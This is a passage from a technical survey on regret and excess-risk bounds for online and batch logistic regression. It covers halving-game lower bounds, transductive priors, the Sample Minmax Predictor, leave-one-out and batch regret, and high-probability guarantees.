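Each extra halving adds ln 2 nats to the learner's loss and doubles the slope that the comparator needs. A comparator of length B therefore has enough slope for about log₂ B rounds, so the adversary can force regret of about ln B. With features scaled to length at most 1, the constants in the example above reduce this by about 3 nats, which leaves almost nothing for B = 20 and about 11 nats for B = 1,000,000.

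Foster and colleagues turned this into a lower bound for d weights. Their Theorem 2 states that if B is at least of order √d ln n, then for every algorithm there is a sequence of n examples, with features of length at most 1, on which its regret is at least of order

d ln( B / (√d ln n) ).

The proof uses a separate halving game for each coordinate. An example in the k-th game has the value z in coordinate k, a constant 1 in one further coordinate, and zeros elsewhere. If the k-th cut-off is c, the weight on coordinate k is δ/c and the shared weight on the constant is −δ, so the log-odds are δ(z/c − 1). Learning one cut-off does not help the learner find the next, so the mistakes add up over the coordinates, and each one adds at least ln 2 to the learner's loss.

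The ln n inside the logarithm comes from keeping the comparator's loss small. The proof sets the depth of the games so that a unit vector classifies every example with a margin of ln n / B. Scaling that vector to length B gives each correct label log-odds of at least ln n, so its loss is at most ln(1 + 1/n) per example and at most 1 nat in total. The √d arises because a vector that handles d cut-offs at once must divide its length among d coordinates.

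In the running setting √d ln n is 44, so the theorem does not apply to B = 20. At B = 1,000,000 its lower bound is about 100 nats without the proof's constants and about 20 with them, while the mixture with a normal prior guarantees regret of at most about 182 nats. Both bounds grow like d ln B, so the mixture's dependence on B is correct up to a constant factor. The two results also agree about the halving game, where a comparator that fits n halvings has length of order 2ⁿ, so a bound of order d ln(Bn) is linear in n.

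### The same cut-off with random points

Now suppose the points are drawn independently from one distribution and labelled in the same way. After n examples, the learner knows the label of every point except those strictly between the largest point labelled −1 and the smallest point labelled +1. Let it assign probability 1/2 to each label inside this gap and probability 1 to the known label outside it.

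How likely is a fresh point to fall into the gap? Take n + 1 independent points and hold one out at random. The other n leave its label open only if it is the largest of the points labelled −1 or the smallest of those labelled +1. At most two of the n + 1 points qualify, so the probability is at most 2/(n + 1), and the expected loss on a fresh point is at most

2 ln 2 / (n + 1).

For a million examples, the bound is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ nats. It also bounds the excess risk, because a steep comparator has almost zero risk. It holds for every distribution of the points, every cut-off and every B.

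The same learner does as badly as possible against the halving adversary because the adversary puts every new point in the gap, even though the gap's length is only a millionth after 20 rounds. After 20 random points, a new random point still lands in the gap with probability up to 2/21, nearly 10%, but this happens less and less often as more points arrive. Over a million random points, the learner's expected total loss is at most 19.3 nats, compared with 693,147 against the adversary.

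The adversary's power comes from choosing each point after seeing the earlier labels. Suppose instead that it must show the learner a fixed set of a million points in advance, and may then choose only their order and labels. A cut-off can divide a million points in 1,000,001 ways. If the labels follow some cut-off, a mixture that gives equal weight to each way has a total loss of at most ln(1,000,001) ≈ 13.8 nats, whatever the order. The adversary can still halve the remaining set, but only about 20 times.

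So far the labels have followed a cut-off exactly. The learner that is certain outside the gap would have infinite loss after a single wrong label, so a general guarantee needs a different method.

### A prior built from the features

Qian, Rakhlin and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Refined Risk Bounds for Unbounded Losses via Transductive Priors*, extend the advantage of a known set of points to logistic regression with arbitrary labels. Their learner knows the set of n feature vectors before the first round, though not their order. Its regret is at most

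6d ln(en)

on every sequence, for any length of the features and any length of the comparator.

The ordinary mixture fails to achieve this because its prior has a fixed width, so the price of a comparator far from the prior's centre has no upper limit. Qian and colleagues replace the prior by one with density proportional to

exp( −α Σ ⟨x,θ⟩² ),

where the sum runs over all the known features and α is a small positive number. This prior penalises large log-odds on the actual examples, not long weight vectors. If someone multiplies every feature by 1,000, the prior shrinks the weights by the same factor and the predictions do not change.

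The regret bound comes from an integral that has an exact solution. The second derivative of logistic loss in the log-odds is at most 1/4, so the total loss at θ is at most the total loss at the comparator u, plus a linear term, plus ⅛ Σ ⟨x, θ − u⟩². With this upper bound in place of the loss, the likelihood times the prior is a normal density up to a constant factor. The same matrix Σ xxᵀ appears in the prior and in the quadratic term, so its determinant cancels. What remains is

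regret against u ≤ α Σ ⟨x,u⟩² + (d/2) ln(1 + 1/(8α)).

In the running setting, no log-odds exceed 20 in absolute value, and α = 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ gives a bound of 86 nats, close to the 81 nats from the ordinary normal prior with λ = B. But the bound still grows with the largest log-odds, M. With the best α it is about d ln M + (d/2) ln n, and in the halving game M is in the millions after 20 rounds.

### Slab experts

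To remove M, Qian and colleagues bound the loss of the best comparator θ̂ on each example. The vector θ = 0 has a total loss of n ln 2, so θ̂ has loss at most n ln 2 on any single example. If θ̂ gives the wrong sign to an example, its log-odds there are at most n ln 2 in absolute value, which is less than n. So θ̂ gives the correct sign to every example where its log-odds exceed n in absolute value.

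This suggests an expert for each weight vector θ, which treats two groups of features differently:

- *Inside the slab*, where |⟨x,θ⟩| is at most n, the expert runs a mixture with the design-dependent prior, built only from the features in the slab.
- *Outside the slab*, the expert gives the sign of ⟨x,θ⟩ probability 1.

The expert for θ̂ incurs no loss outside its slab. Inside the slab, the squared log-odds sum to at most n · n² = n³, so with α = 1/n³ the first term of the regret bound is at most 1. The second term is (d/2) ln(1 + n³/8). For ten parameters and a million rounds, the two terms add up to at most 198 nats.

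The learner does not know θ̂, so it averages the predictions of all the experts, again weighting each by how well it predicted the past. There are infinitely many weight vectors θ but only finitely many different experts, because an expert depends only on how θ's two parallel boundaries divide the n known features. Counting these divisions gives at most (en/d)^(4d) experts. If the experts start with equal weights, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of θ̂'s expert by at most the logarithm of this number, which is 4d ln(en/d), or 500 nats here. An expert loses all its weight if it is certain and wrong, but θ̂'s expert never is, so the mixture's total loss stays finite.

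The total is 698 nats, or 889 by the simpler, looser formula 6d ln(en). That is about ten times the ordinary mixture's bound for B = 20, which also does not require knowing the features in advance. The new bound matters because it does not grow with B.

The constant 6 is also far from the best possible. Chardon and colleagues bound the logarithm of the Shtarkov sum by 125 nats in the same situation, and the ordinary mixture's bound is larger than this once B is above about 3,300. Normalized maximum likelihood attains the 125-nat bound, but computing it directly means going through all 2ⁿ label sequences.

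### From known features to fresh data

A learner that predicts on independent draws can know all the features in advance, although this sounds like a strong assumption for a sequential learner. It has the whole training sample before it has to predict, and it sees the fresh example's feature vector before it must output a probability.

Qian and colleagues therefore run their learner on n + 1 feature vectors, the n from the sample and that of the new example whose label they want to predict. In round t, the learner uses the labels of the first t − 1 examples. The final prediction is the average of the probabilities that the n + 1 predictors give for the new example.

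The usual proof of online-to-batch conversion does not apply here, because the predictor in round t has already used the features of example t to build its prior. Symmetry replaces independence. The fresh example and example t come from the same distribution, the predictor in round t has seen neither of their labels, and the learner treats the known features as an unordered set. Swapping the two examples therefore changes nothing in distribution, and the expected loss on the fresh example equals the expected loss in round t. Adding up the rounds gives an expected excess risk of at most

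6d ln(e(n + 1)) / (n + 1)

for every distribution of features and labels, against the best weight vector of any length. In the running setting this is 0.00089. Applying the same argument to normalized maximum likelihood, which also ignores the order of the features, lowers the bound to about 0.000125.

So when d is at least 2 and the weights are unlimited, the smallest regret per round that a learner can guarantee is 0.693 nats for every n, while the excess risk shrinks to zero at the rate ln n / n. The weights must therefore be bounded for the guaranteed regret per round to shrink to zero, but not for the excess risk to do so.

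The guarantee has two limitations. The prior depends on the features of the fresh example, so the learner has to repeat the whole calculation for each new prediction instead of storing a fixed function. The bound also holds only on average over samples. Existing proofs of high-probability bounds rely on a martingale structure, in which each round is fresh given the past, and this structure does not hold when the features are known. Qian and colleagues leave a high-probability bound as an open problem.

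### Cost, and a version that runs in polynomial time

Sampling from a single slab expert's posterior takes a number of steps polynomial in n and d, so the obstacle is the number of experts. Qian and colleagues list them using the support vector machine, an algorithm that finds the separating hyperplane with the largest margin. At most d + 1 labelled points determine its answer, so running it on every labelled set of up to d + 1 points produces every possible division by a single hyperplane. Pairs of these divisions give the slabs. This takes on the order of (2n)^(d+1) runs, or about 2 × 10⁶⁹ for ten parameters and a million examples. The running time is polynomial in n for fixed d but exponential in d.

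Under stronger assumptions two experts are enough. Suppose that the features are uniform on a sphere of radius √d or have a standard normal distribution, and that the labels follow a logistic model with some θ⋆ of unknown length. The learner sets aside a second sample of n examples and combines two predictors:

- a mixture with the design-dependent prior over all features, with α = 1/(n + 1)⁹
- a linear separator that a support vector machine fits to the second sample, which gives its preferred label a probability of 1 − 1/(2n)

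If θ⋆ has length at most n⁴, the log-odds are small enough for the first predictor. If θ⋆ is longer, few features land close enough to the boundary for their labels to be noisy, and the second sample is linearly separable with probability at least 1 − d/n. The fitted separator then disagrees with θ⋆ on only a fraction of order (d + ln n)/n of fresh features. In both cases the expected excess risk is of order

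(d + ln n) ln n / n,

which is 0.0003 in the running setting without the constant, and the length of θ⋆ does not appear. Qian and colleagues point out that a proper learner cannot match this, since a lower bound by Hsu and Mazumdar for proper learners does depend on that length.

### How regret with known features grows with B

The bound 6d ln(en) shows that regret with known features stays finite as B grows, but not how it approaches its limit. In *Phase Transition of Regret for Logistic Regression with Large Weights*, Drmota, Jacquet and colleagues (2026) study this for feature vectors drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. They average the minimax regret over the features and let B grow as a power of n, with d fixed.

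| Limit on the weights | Leading term of the regret | d = 10, n = 1,000,000 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = nᵃ with a < 1/4 | ((1 + a)/2) d ln n | 69 to 86 nats | proved in 2025 |
| B between n^(1/4) and n | the same formula, up to d ln n | 86 to 138 nats | conjecture |
| B at least of order n ln n | between (d − 1) ln n and (d + 1) ln n | 124 to 152 nats | proved in 2026 |

The regret in the first row is the familiar (d/2) ln n plus (d/2) ln B. With known features, it levels off near d ln n once B is about as large as n, whereas it grows without limit in B when the adversary chooses the features along the way. Drmota and colleagues had earlier conjectured, from a heuristic argument, that the regret levels off as soon as B exceeds √n. They now withdraw that conjecture, and their proofs do not settle how the regret behaves when B is between n^(1/4) and n.

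A geometric argument gives the lower bound in the last row. In the space of weight vectors, each feature x defines a hyperplane, the set of θ with ⟨θ,x⟩ = 0. The n hyperplanes cut the space into cone-shaped regions, and within one region every θ gives the same signs to all n features. A long enough vector in a region gives the corresponding label sequence a probability close to 1. Each region therefore adds at least 1 to the Shtarkov sum when the weights are unlimited. If every d of the feature vectors are linearly independent, the number of regions is

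2 · Σ C(n − 1, i), with i running from 0 to d − 1.

For the cut-off problem, where d = 2, this count is 2n, because a logistic curve can place its cut-off in n + 1 positions and slope up or down, and two of the resulting 2(n + 1) label sequences are duplicates. For ten parameters and a million features, the logarithm of the count is 112 nats. The upper bound from Chardon and colleagues is 125 nats, so the regret with unlimited weights is between 112 and 125 nats. The leading terms in the table are less accurate at this size because they omit terms that depend on d.

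The argument also explains why the change comes at B ≈ n. The regions are so narrow that a direction in the middle of one is typically at a distance of order 1/n from the nearest hyperplane. The weight vector therefore needs a length of order n before its log-odds on the feature that defines that hyperplane are clearly different from zero. Shorter vectors add less to the sum.

### A margin instead of known features

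A learner that does not know the features can also escape the dependence on B if the data are linearly separable with some room to spare. The margin γ is the largest number for which some unit vector u satisfies y⟨u,x⟩ ≥ γ on every example. Di Gennaro and colleagues analyse the mixture with a normal prior of standard deviation B in each direction. They prove that for d ≥ 2, once B exceeds

2(2 + √2) ln(2n) / (γ√(d − 1)),

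the mixture's total loss is at most

(d − 1) ln(2R/γ) + c ln d,

where c is an absolute constant that they do not compute. The regret cannot be larger than the total loss, since the comparator's loss is never negative. Neither B nor n appears in the bound.

As for bounded weights, the proof looks for a set of weight vectors with high likelihood and measures its prior mass.

1. Directions close to u still classify every example correctly. A direction at angle φ to u does so if tan φ is less than γ/R. These directions form a cap on the sphere, which contains a fraction of about (γ/2R)^(d−1) of all directions.
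2. A vector in such a direction (slightly away from the edge of the cap) has log-odds of at least ln(2n) on every correct label if it is long enough. Its total loss is then at most 1/2.
3. The normal prior treats all directions equally. If B is above the threshold, at least half of its mass lies at lengths that are large enough for step 2.

The main term is minus the logarithm of the cap's share, and the other factors contribute only constants. A larger B moves more of the prior mass to long vectors, which does no harm when the data are separable.

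With γ = 0.1, d = 10 and a million rounds, the threshold for B is about 330 and the main term is 27 nats. At B = 330, the general bound for the mixture is about 102 nats, and it grows with B. Reducing γ to 0.01 raises the main term to 48 nats.

The halving game has separable data, so this bound applies to it too. After 20 rounds the margin is between 2⁻²² and 2⁻²¹, and R is at most √2. With d = 2 the main term is about 16 nats, slightly more than the 13.9 nats of loss that the adversary is certain to force. Each further round halves the margin and raises the main term by ln 2, which is exactly the learner's minimum loss per round. The lower bound by Foster and colleagues is also consistent with this bound. Their sequences have a margin of ln n / B, so ln(1/γ) is ln(B/ln n), and the dependence on B returns because the adversary shrinks the margin as B grows.

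Consider the directions that classify all past examples correctly. On separable data, as B tends to infinity, the mixture's probability of +1 approaches the share of these directions that also label the new example +1. This limit is well defined, unlike the maximum likelihood estimate, and it is close to 0 or 1 only when nearly all of these directions give the new example the same label.

Random features usually leave a margin of order 1/n, for the same reason that the gap around a random cut-off shrinks like 1/n. Di Gennaro and colleagues show this for independent standard normal features and labels from a logistic model whose θ⋆ has length B. If B is at least of order n ln n / δ, the data are separable with a margin of at least δ/(6n), with probability at least 1 − δ. The regret is then of order d ln n, even though the learner did not know the features beforehand. For d = 10, a million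 rounds and δ = 0.05, B must be at least about 4 billion, and the main term of the regret is 194 nats.

The margin bound requires a separator that puts every example on the correct side. If even one label makes this impossible, only the general guarantee of order d ln(Bn) remains.

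## A predictor built for the next example: excess risk without the log n

For fresh data, the guarantee of order d ln(Bn) becomes an expected excess risk of order d ln(Bn)/n. As in the coin problem, the log n comes from the early rounds, when the sequential learner has seen few examples. A learner that has n independent examples and needs to make only one prediction can skip those rounds. Mourtada and Gaïffas designed the Sample Minmax Predictor (SMP) for this situation.

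### Two fits with a virtual label

To predict the label at a new feature vector x, the SMP does the following:

1. It adds the example (x, +1) to the n training examples, fits the model by maximum likelihood, and records the probability s₊ that this fit gives to +1 at x.
2. It adds (x, −1) instead, fits the model again, and records the probability s₋ that this second fit gives to −1 at x.
3. It predicts +1 with probability s₊/(s₊ + s₋) and −1 with probability s₋/(s₊ + s₋).

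Each fit was trained with the label in question, which slightly raises the probability it assigns to that label, so s₊ + s₋ is at least 1. Dividing by the sum corrects for this.

Suppose a coin has shown 7 heads in 10 tosses. Adding a head to the data gives a fitted probability of heads of 8/11 = 0.727, and adding a tail instead gives a fitted probability of tails of 4/11 = 0.364. The SMP divides the first number by their sum, 12/11, so it gives heads the probability 8/12 = 0.667. For k heads in n tosses, the same calculation gives (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is the add-one rule.

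In the cut-off problem, maximum likelihood assigns probability 0 or 1 to a point inside the gap, depending on which separating cut-off the software returns. Either virtual label can be fit perfectly there, so s₊ = s₋ = 1 and the SMP predicts 1/2. The SMP is an improper learner because each x gets its own pair of fits, which makes the log-odds a nonlinear function of x.

### The exchangeability argument

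Let θ̂ be the maximum likelihood fit to n + 1 independent examples, namely the training sample and the fresh example (X, Y) with its true label. The bound on the SMP's excess risk follows in four steps.

1. As in online-to-batch conversion, the expected average loss of θ̂ on the n + 1 examples is at most L⋆.
2. Swapping the fresh example with a training example changes neither the distribution of the data nor θ̂. The expected loss of θ̂ on the fresh example therefore equals its expected average loss and is also at most L⋆.
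3. The expected excess risk of any predictor q is therefore at most the expected value of ln( p_θ̂(Y | X) / q(Y | X) ).
4. The learner does not know Y, but θ̂ must be one of the two virtual fits. The ratio in step 3 is s₊/q(+1) or s₋/q(−1). Since the two values of q add up to 1, the larger ratio is at least s₊ + s₋. The SMP makes both ratios equal to s₊ + s₋.

The result is

E[L(q)] − L⋆ ≤ E[ln(s₊ + s₋)].

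This is Shtarkov's argument for minimax regret, applied to the last label alone. For the coin, s₊ + s₋ is always (n + 2)/(n + 1), which gives ln(1 + 1/(n + 1)), the same bound as for the add-one rule. With d separate coins the bound is at most d/(n + 1), whatever their biases and however unevenly the tosses fall among them. For ten coins and a million tosses this is 0.00001 nats, and the bound holds with no limit on the weights.

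The inequality is strict only because step 1 drops the gap between L⋆ and the expected minimum of the average training loss. In a regular model, E[ln(s₊ + s₋)] is about d/n, even if the model is misspecified, and the dropped gap is about tr(H⁻¹G)/(2n), where H and G are the matrices from the first section. The SMP's excess risk is therefore about

(d − ½ tr(H⁻¹G)) / n.

In a well-specified model the trace is d, and the SMP has the same excess risk as maximum likelihood, d/(2n). A larger trace raises the excess risk of maximum likelihood but lowers that of the SMP, which can become negative.

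### A case where the plain version learns nothing

The bound E[ln(s₊ + s₋)] holds for every distribution, but it need not be small. Fogel and Feder, who call the same formula predictive normalized maximum likelihood, give a simple class on which the bound stays large. In this class the label is +1 at one unknown point and −1 everywhere else. After any number of −1 labels, a new point could still be the special one, so both virtual fits are perfect and the prediction is 1/2.

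Logistic regression with three weights has the same problem. Let the features be (1, cos φ, sin φ)/√2 with a uniformly random angle φ, and let every label be −1. A straight line can separate any single point on a circle from all the others, so the model can fit a virtual label of +1 at a new point perfectly, just as it can fit −1. The SMP therefore predicts 1/2 at every new point. Its excess risk is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for every n, although an intercept alone would predict almost perfectly.

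### The ridge version

Mourtada and Gaïffas therefore add a ridge penalty, which discourages long weight vectors. Both fits minimise the total loss plus R²‖θ‖². Before normalising, the SMP also multiplies each fit's probability by exp(−R²‖θ‖²/(n + 1)), where θ is that fit's own weight vector. For features of length at most R and any distribution of labels, the expected excess risk against weight vectors of length at most B is at most

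(e·d + B²R²) / n,

with e ≈ 2.72. The bound holds for all B at once, so the learner does not need to know B.

The bound has no factor exp(BR) because s₊ + s₋ − 1 is the difference between the probabilities that the two fits give to +1 at x. The proof therefore has to control how much one label can change a probability, rather than a loss. If the two fits have log-odds of 10.5 and 10 at x, their probabilities differ by only 0.00002, while their losses on the label −1 differ by 0.5. The rest of the proof has three steps.

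1. Changing the virtual label from −1 to +1 subtracts exactly ⟨θ,x⟩ from the total loss. The penalty guarantees a curvature of at least 2R² in every direction, so the fitted log-odds at x move by at most 1/2.
2. Over such a short distance the curvature hardly changes. The probability at x then moves by at most e · p(1 − p) · xᵀA⁻¹x, where p is the fitted probability and A is the matrix of second derivatives of the penalised total loss, both for the fit with the true label.
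3. By symmetry, the expected value of this quantity equals its expected average over all n + 1 examples. The matrices p(1 − p)xxᵀ add up to A without the penalty's share, so the terms p(1 − p) · xᵀA⁻¹x add up to at most d.

Where the fitted probability p is near 0 or 1, the curvature is low and xᵀA⁻¹x can be large, but the factor p(1 − p) is also small and cancels the effect.

Foster and colleagues asked for a practical learner with fast rates and no exponential factor, and the SMP provides one for independent data. Each prediction requires two new fits, which can start from the fit to the training sample. With ten parameters and a million examples, one Newton step takes about 10⁸ operations. The SMP is therefore slower than ordinary logistic regression, which needs only an inner product per prediction, but much faster than running the mixture predictor with a sampler that has guarantees.

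### When the bound without log n is smaller

Ignoring constants, the SMP's bound in the running setting, (d + B²)/n, is 0.00041, and the mixture's, d ln(Bn)/n, is 0.00017, so the bound with the log n is smaller. The SMP's bound becomes the smaller one only at n ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶. With the explicit constants of both bounds, and a normal prior of standard deviation B/√d for the mixture, that point moves to about 5 × 10³⁶ examples.

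The SMP does better when the weights have a smaller norm. The table gives the explicit excess-risk bounds for d = 10 and n = 1,000,000, in millionths of a nat.

| B | Ridge SMP | Mixture, after online-to-batch conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 44 |
| 3 | 36 | 55 |
| 5 | 52 | 60 |
| 10 | 127 | 67 |
| 20 | 427 | 74 |

The two bounds cross near B = 6. In general, the SMP's bound is smaller when B²R² is small compared with d ln n. Mourtada and Gaïffas argue that BR of order √d is a natural scale. If the features spread evenly in all directions and typical log-odds stay moderate, BR grows like √d, and the SMP's bound is of order d/n. At BR = √d, the SMP's bound is below the mixture's once there are about 2,500 examples per parameter, or 25,000 for d = 10.

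The SMP's bound of 0.00043 is also about 47 times smaller than gradient descent's guarantee of 0.02, but slightly larger than 0.0003, the excess risk that no proper learner can avoid in the worst case. The bounds therefore don't prove that the SMP beats the best proper learner at a million examples. They do prove it for larger samples, up to n of order exp(B), because √(B/n) shrinks more slowly than B²/n.

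It is unclear whether the factor of B² is necessary. For linear regression with normal noise of known variance, Mourtada and Gaïffas prove a bound of 5d ln(2 + BR/√d)/(n + 1) for a ridge SMP, which has no log n and grows only logarithmically with B. For d = 10, B = 20 and a million examples, this would be 0.00011. They don't prove a similar bound for logistic regression. When d is very large, a stronger penalty gives a logistic bound of about 1.17·BR/√n, which does not depend on d. For the same B and n, this is 0.023, close to gradient descent's guarantee.

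### What the bound leaves open for sequences

The proof compares one prediction with one fit, without starting from a regret bound or adding up losses over rounds. It doesn't imply a regret bound either, because Step 2 of the exchangeability argument needs the fresh example to be interchangeable with the training examples. This fails when an adversary chooses the next feature vector after seeing the earlier labels.

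One can run the ridge SMP round by round on independent data and add up the excess-risk bounds. The sum of 1/t grows like log n, so the log n returns in the cumulative bound. Over a million rounds the sum is about 14.4, so the cumulative excess risk is at most about 6,100 nats in the running setting. This bound applies to an average over independent draws, while the mixture guarantees regret of at most 74 nats on every sequence.

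Mourtada and Gaïffas leave an online version as an open problem. The most similar method with a regret bound is AIOLI, by Jézéquel and colleagues. It puts both virtual labels into a single fit, whereas the SMP uses two separate fits and normalises.

### When minimax regret is infinite

Mourtada and Gaïffas also object that online-to-batch conversion gives no finite bound for some unbounded classes, because their minimax regret is infinite.

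Their example is a sequence of real numbers and the class of normal distributions with variance 1 and unknown mean. The loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted density. In the first round, the learner must choose a density over the whole real line before seeing any data. The adversary can then pick a number where that density is arbitrarily small, while the best normal distribution in hindsight is centered on that number, so the regret after one round has no upper limit.

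After n observations the problem disappears, because the learner can centre its prediction on the sample mean. The SMP predicts a normal distribution with that mean and variance (1 + 1/n)², and its expected excess risk is at most ln(1 + 1/n) for every distribution with a finite mean. With variance 1 + 1/n instead, the expected excess risk is exactly ½ ln(1 + 1/n) for every distribution with finite variance, and no learner can guarantee less.

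Misspecification shows how these predictors differ from maximum likelihood. Suppose the true variance is 100 and n = 1,000:

- maximum likelihood, which keeps the variance at 1, has an expected excess risk of 0.05 nats
- the SMP has −0.049, because its slightly wider distribution suits the scattered data better than any member of the class does
- the predictor with variance 1 + 1/n has 0.0005

The objection is weaker for logistic regression. The minimax regret is at most n ln 2, but with unlimited weights it reaches this value, so converting regret to excess risk gives only the trivial bound. The SMP does not solve this problem either, because its plain version fails on the circle and the bound for its ridge version grows with B². Qian and colleagues use a different method to obtain a distribution-free rate of order d ln n / n, which still includes the log n.

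### Leave-one-out regret

Leave-one-out regret, the measure by Fogel and Feder that appeared in the coin problem, needs no distribution but still judges every prediction as if it came last. With features, the learner also sees the feature vector xₜ of the held-out example, and its regret on a fixed sequence of N examples is

max over θ of (1/N) Σₜ ln( p_θ(yₜ | xₜ) / q(yₜ | xₜ, the other N − 1 examples) ).

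Leave-one-out regret compares the learner with the best parameter for the realised sequence, as ordinary regret does, but the learner predicts each example using the other N − 1, so it has a nearly full sample, as in excess risk. By the swapping argument above, any bound on a learner's leave-one-out regret that holds for every sequence also bounds its expected excess risk after N − 1 independent examples.

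The halving adversary is much weaker under this measure. An online learner's total loss on the adversary's 20 points is at least 13.9 nats, but when each point is held out in turn, only the two next to the cut-off are uncertain, as with random points. The leave-one-out regret is therefore at most 2 ln 2 / 20 ≈ 0.07 nats per example.

The ridge SMP also has leave-one-out regret at most (e·d + B²R²)/N on every fixed sequence, where N = n + 1. The same steps that prove its excess risk bound also prove this, because they use randomness only to replace the fresh example with an average over all N examples, and leave-one-out regret is already such an average.

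For a coin, no rule has a smaller worst case than the add-one rule's ln(1 + 1/N). Suppose, for contradiction, that some rule stays below that value on all sequences.

- On the all-tails sequence, it must give heads less probability than the add-one rule does after N − 1 tails.
- On a sequence with one head, it therefore loses more than the add-one rule when that head is held out. To make up for this, it must lose less on the tails, so it gives heads a lower probability than the add-one rule does after one head and N − 2 tails.
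- The same reasoning applies to two heads, three heads and so on. On the all-heads sequence, the rule then gives heads too little probability and has regret above ln(1 + 1/N), which contradicts the assumption.

Expanding the logarithm gives 1/N − 1/(2N²), the value that Fogel and Feder had found numerically.

This is about twice 1/(2N), the smallest worst-case excess risk for independent tosses, although the learner's estimate is more accurate in the held-out setting. With 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, holding out a head leaves 499 heads among the other 999 tosses, and holding out a tail leaves 499 tails. The learner therefore always underestimates the probability of the held-out outcome, though by only 0.0005. With independent tosses, the estimate is typically off by 0.016, but the errors go both ways, so their first-order effects cancel and only the squared errors remain.

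| Measure for 1,000 tosses | Data | Tosses the learner has seen | Smallest value any rule can guarantee, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret per round | any sequence | the earlier ones | 0.0037 |
| Leave-one-out regret | any sequence | all the others | 0.0010 |
| Expected excess risk | independent draws | a full sample | about 0.0005 |

With features, the log n factor can return. Fogel and Feder study classes that split the feature vectors into two groups and give each group its own label probabilities. Let d be the VC dimension of the allowed splits, which is the largest number of points they can divide in every possible way. If the feature vectors are all different, the leave-one-out regret is at most about d ln N / N, and for some classes no predictor can guarantee much less.

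The class with one special point shows why. Suppose a learner sees N − 1 labels of −1 and gives the label +1 probability q at the held-out point. If all labels are −1, it loses about q on every point. If one point is special, the learner loses ln(1/q) only when that point is held out, so its average loss over the N points is about ln(1/q)/N. The worst case is smallest when these two averages are equal. For a million points, both are then about 0.000011, which is of order ln N / N.

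Since the points can lie on a circle, this lower bound also applies to logistic regression with three weights of unlimited length. It holds even for independent draws, because a sample of n draws from n equally likely points on the circle misses about 37% of them, and the learner cannot tell whether a missed point is the special one. So with weights of unlimited length, no learner can have a distribution-free bound on excess risk without the log n.

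### Batch regret

Despite its name, batch regret is closer to excess risk. *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction* (Bondaschi and Gastpar, 2025) studies a learner that trains on n independent batches of ℓ symbols each and then predicts a fresh batch of ℓ symbols. It assumes that some member of the class generated all the data. Batch regret is the expected logarithm of the ratio of the fresh batch's true probability to the learner's probability for it. When each batch is one symbol, this is the expected excess risk in a well-specified model.

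Their theorem expresses the minimax batch regret, the smallest achievable worst-case batch regret, as a maximum over prior distributions on the parameter. The quantity maximized is the information the fresh batch carries about the parameter beyond what the training batches provide. Every prior therefore gives a lower bound on the minimax batch regret, and the mixture predictor with the maximizing prior attains it.

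For coin tosses, a uniform prior on the bias gives a lower bound of about

½ ln(1 + 1/n),

provided that ℓ grows at least like some power of n. The formula is the difference between two cumulative excess risks, about ½ ln((n + 1)ℓ) for n + 1 batches and ½ ln(nℓ) for the first n. After 1,000 training batches it is 0.0005 nats for the whole fresh batch, however long the batch is. For moderate biases, rules that add a constant between 1/2 and 1 to each count attain the same leading term, as they do for single tosses.

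Bondaschi and Gastpar also define a family of measures with a parameter α ≥ 1. At α = 1 the measure is batch regret, and as α tends to infinity it becomes a worst case over both the training data and the fresh batch. In that limit the training data don't help, and the measure equals the worst-case regret of a learner that has seen none.

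## Small regret and small average excess risk, but a poor predictor half the time

The excess-risk bounds for the mixture predictor and the SMP hold only on average over samples. But anyone who trains a model has only one sample, and would rather have a bound that holds on, say, 99% of samples. A small average excess risk is enough to give such a bound for a proper learner, but not for an improper one, because an improper learner's excess risk can be negative on some samples and cancel large positive values on others.

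### What a small mean allows

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its mean with probability at most 1/k. Gradient descent has a mean excess risk of at most 0.02 in the running setting, so its excess risk is above 0.2 on at most 10% of samples. *A Note on High-Probability versus In-Expectation Guarantees of Generalization Bounds* (2020) concludes from this inequality that a bound in expectation always implies one with high probability, but its premise that excess risk is never negative is true only of proper learners.

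Suppose that an improper learner has excess risk +c/√n on half of all samples and −c/√n on the other half. Its average excess risk is zero, so it satisfies every bound of order 1/n on that average. With c = 1 and a million examples, half of the samples give an excess risk of 0.001, about 14 times the mixture predictor's bound of 0.000074 on average excess risk. With 100 million examples, the ratio is about 100.

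### A logistic mixture that behaves this way

The two-parameter construction by Hazan and colleagues gives a less artificial example. All labels are +1, and 2% of the examples are rare ones of two kinds, right and left. Suppose the right kind is slightly more frequent, with a tilt of ε = 0.0053. The learner is a mixture with a uniform prior on the segment of weight vectors from (−8.7, 18) to (8.7, 18), and the comparison class is the same segment. The best vector is then the right end, (8.7, 18).

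The mixture's regret on such data is about 7 nats, so if online-to-batch conversion keeps the predictor from a randomly chosen round, the expected excess risk is at most about 0.000007. But the posterior moves almost entirely to one end of the segment as soon as one kind of rare example is a few ahead. If the left kind is ahead in the chosen round, the learner predicts like the left end, whose excess risk is 0.0013.

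| Rare examples seen up to the chosen round | Share of runs | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| right kind ahead by 2 or more | 68% | about 0 |
| left kind ahead by 2 or more | 30% | about +0.0013 |
| one kind ahead by 1 | 1% | about −0.02 |
| exactly level | 0.5% | −0.073 |

The mean excess risk is about −0.0002, well within the guarantee, but in 30% of runs the excess risk is nearly 200 times the bound on the mean. These runs are offset by rare ones in which the two kinds are level, so the posterior is spread over the whole segment and the mixture predicts much better than any single vector. With a weaker tilt, ε = 0.001, the learner ends up on the wrong side in about 46% of runs, with an excess risk of 0.00025.

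Averaging the successive predictors, the more common form of conversion, avoids the problem on this distribution. Even if the right kind was ahead in only 1% of the rounds, the average gives right examples about 1% of the probability that the right end gives them. Its loss is 4.6 nats higher than the right end's on each right example but about 12 nats lower on each left one, so the average beats every vector on the segment. This result is for one distribution and doesn't prove a high-probability bound for the averaged mixture.

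### Audibert's lower bound

For squared loss, averaging does not always help. Audibert (2007), in *Progressive mixture rules are deviation suboptimal*, studied exponential weights over a finite set G of prediction functions. This algorithm multiplies each function's weight by exp(−η · loss) after every example, and the progressive mixture rule averages its successive predictions. The expected excess risk of this rule is of order ln|G|/n. An earlier report on the same result, *No fast exponential deviation inequalities for the progressive mixture rule*, states the lower bound as follows: for every n there are a probability a > 0, a set G and a distribution such that, with probability at least a, the excess risk exceeds

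c √( ln(|G|/a) / n ),

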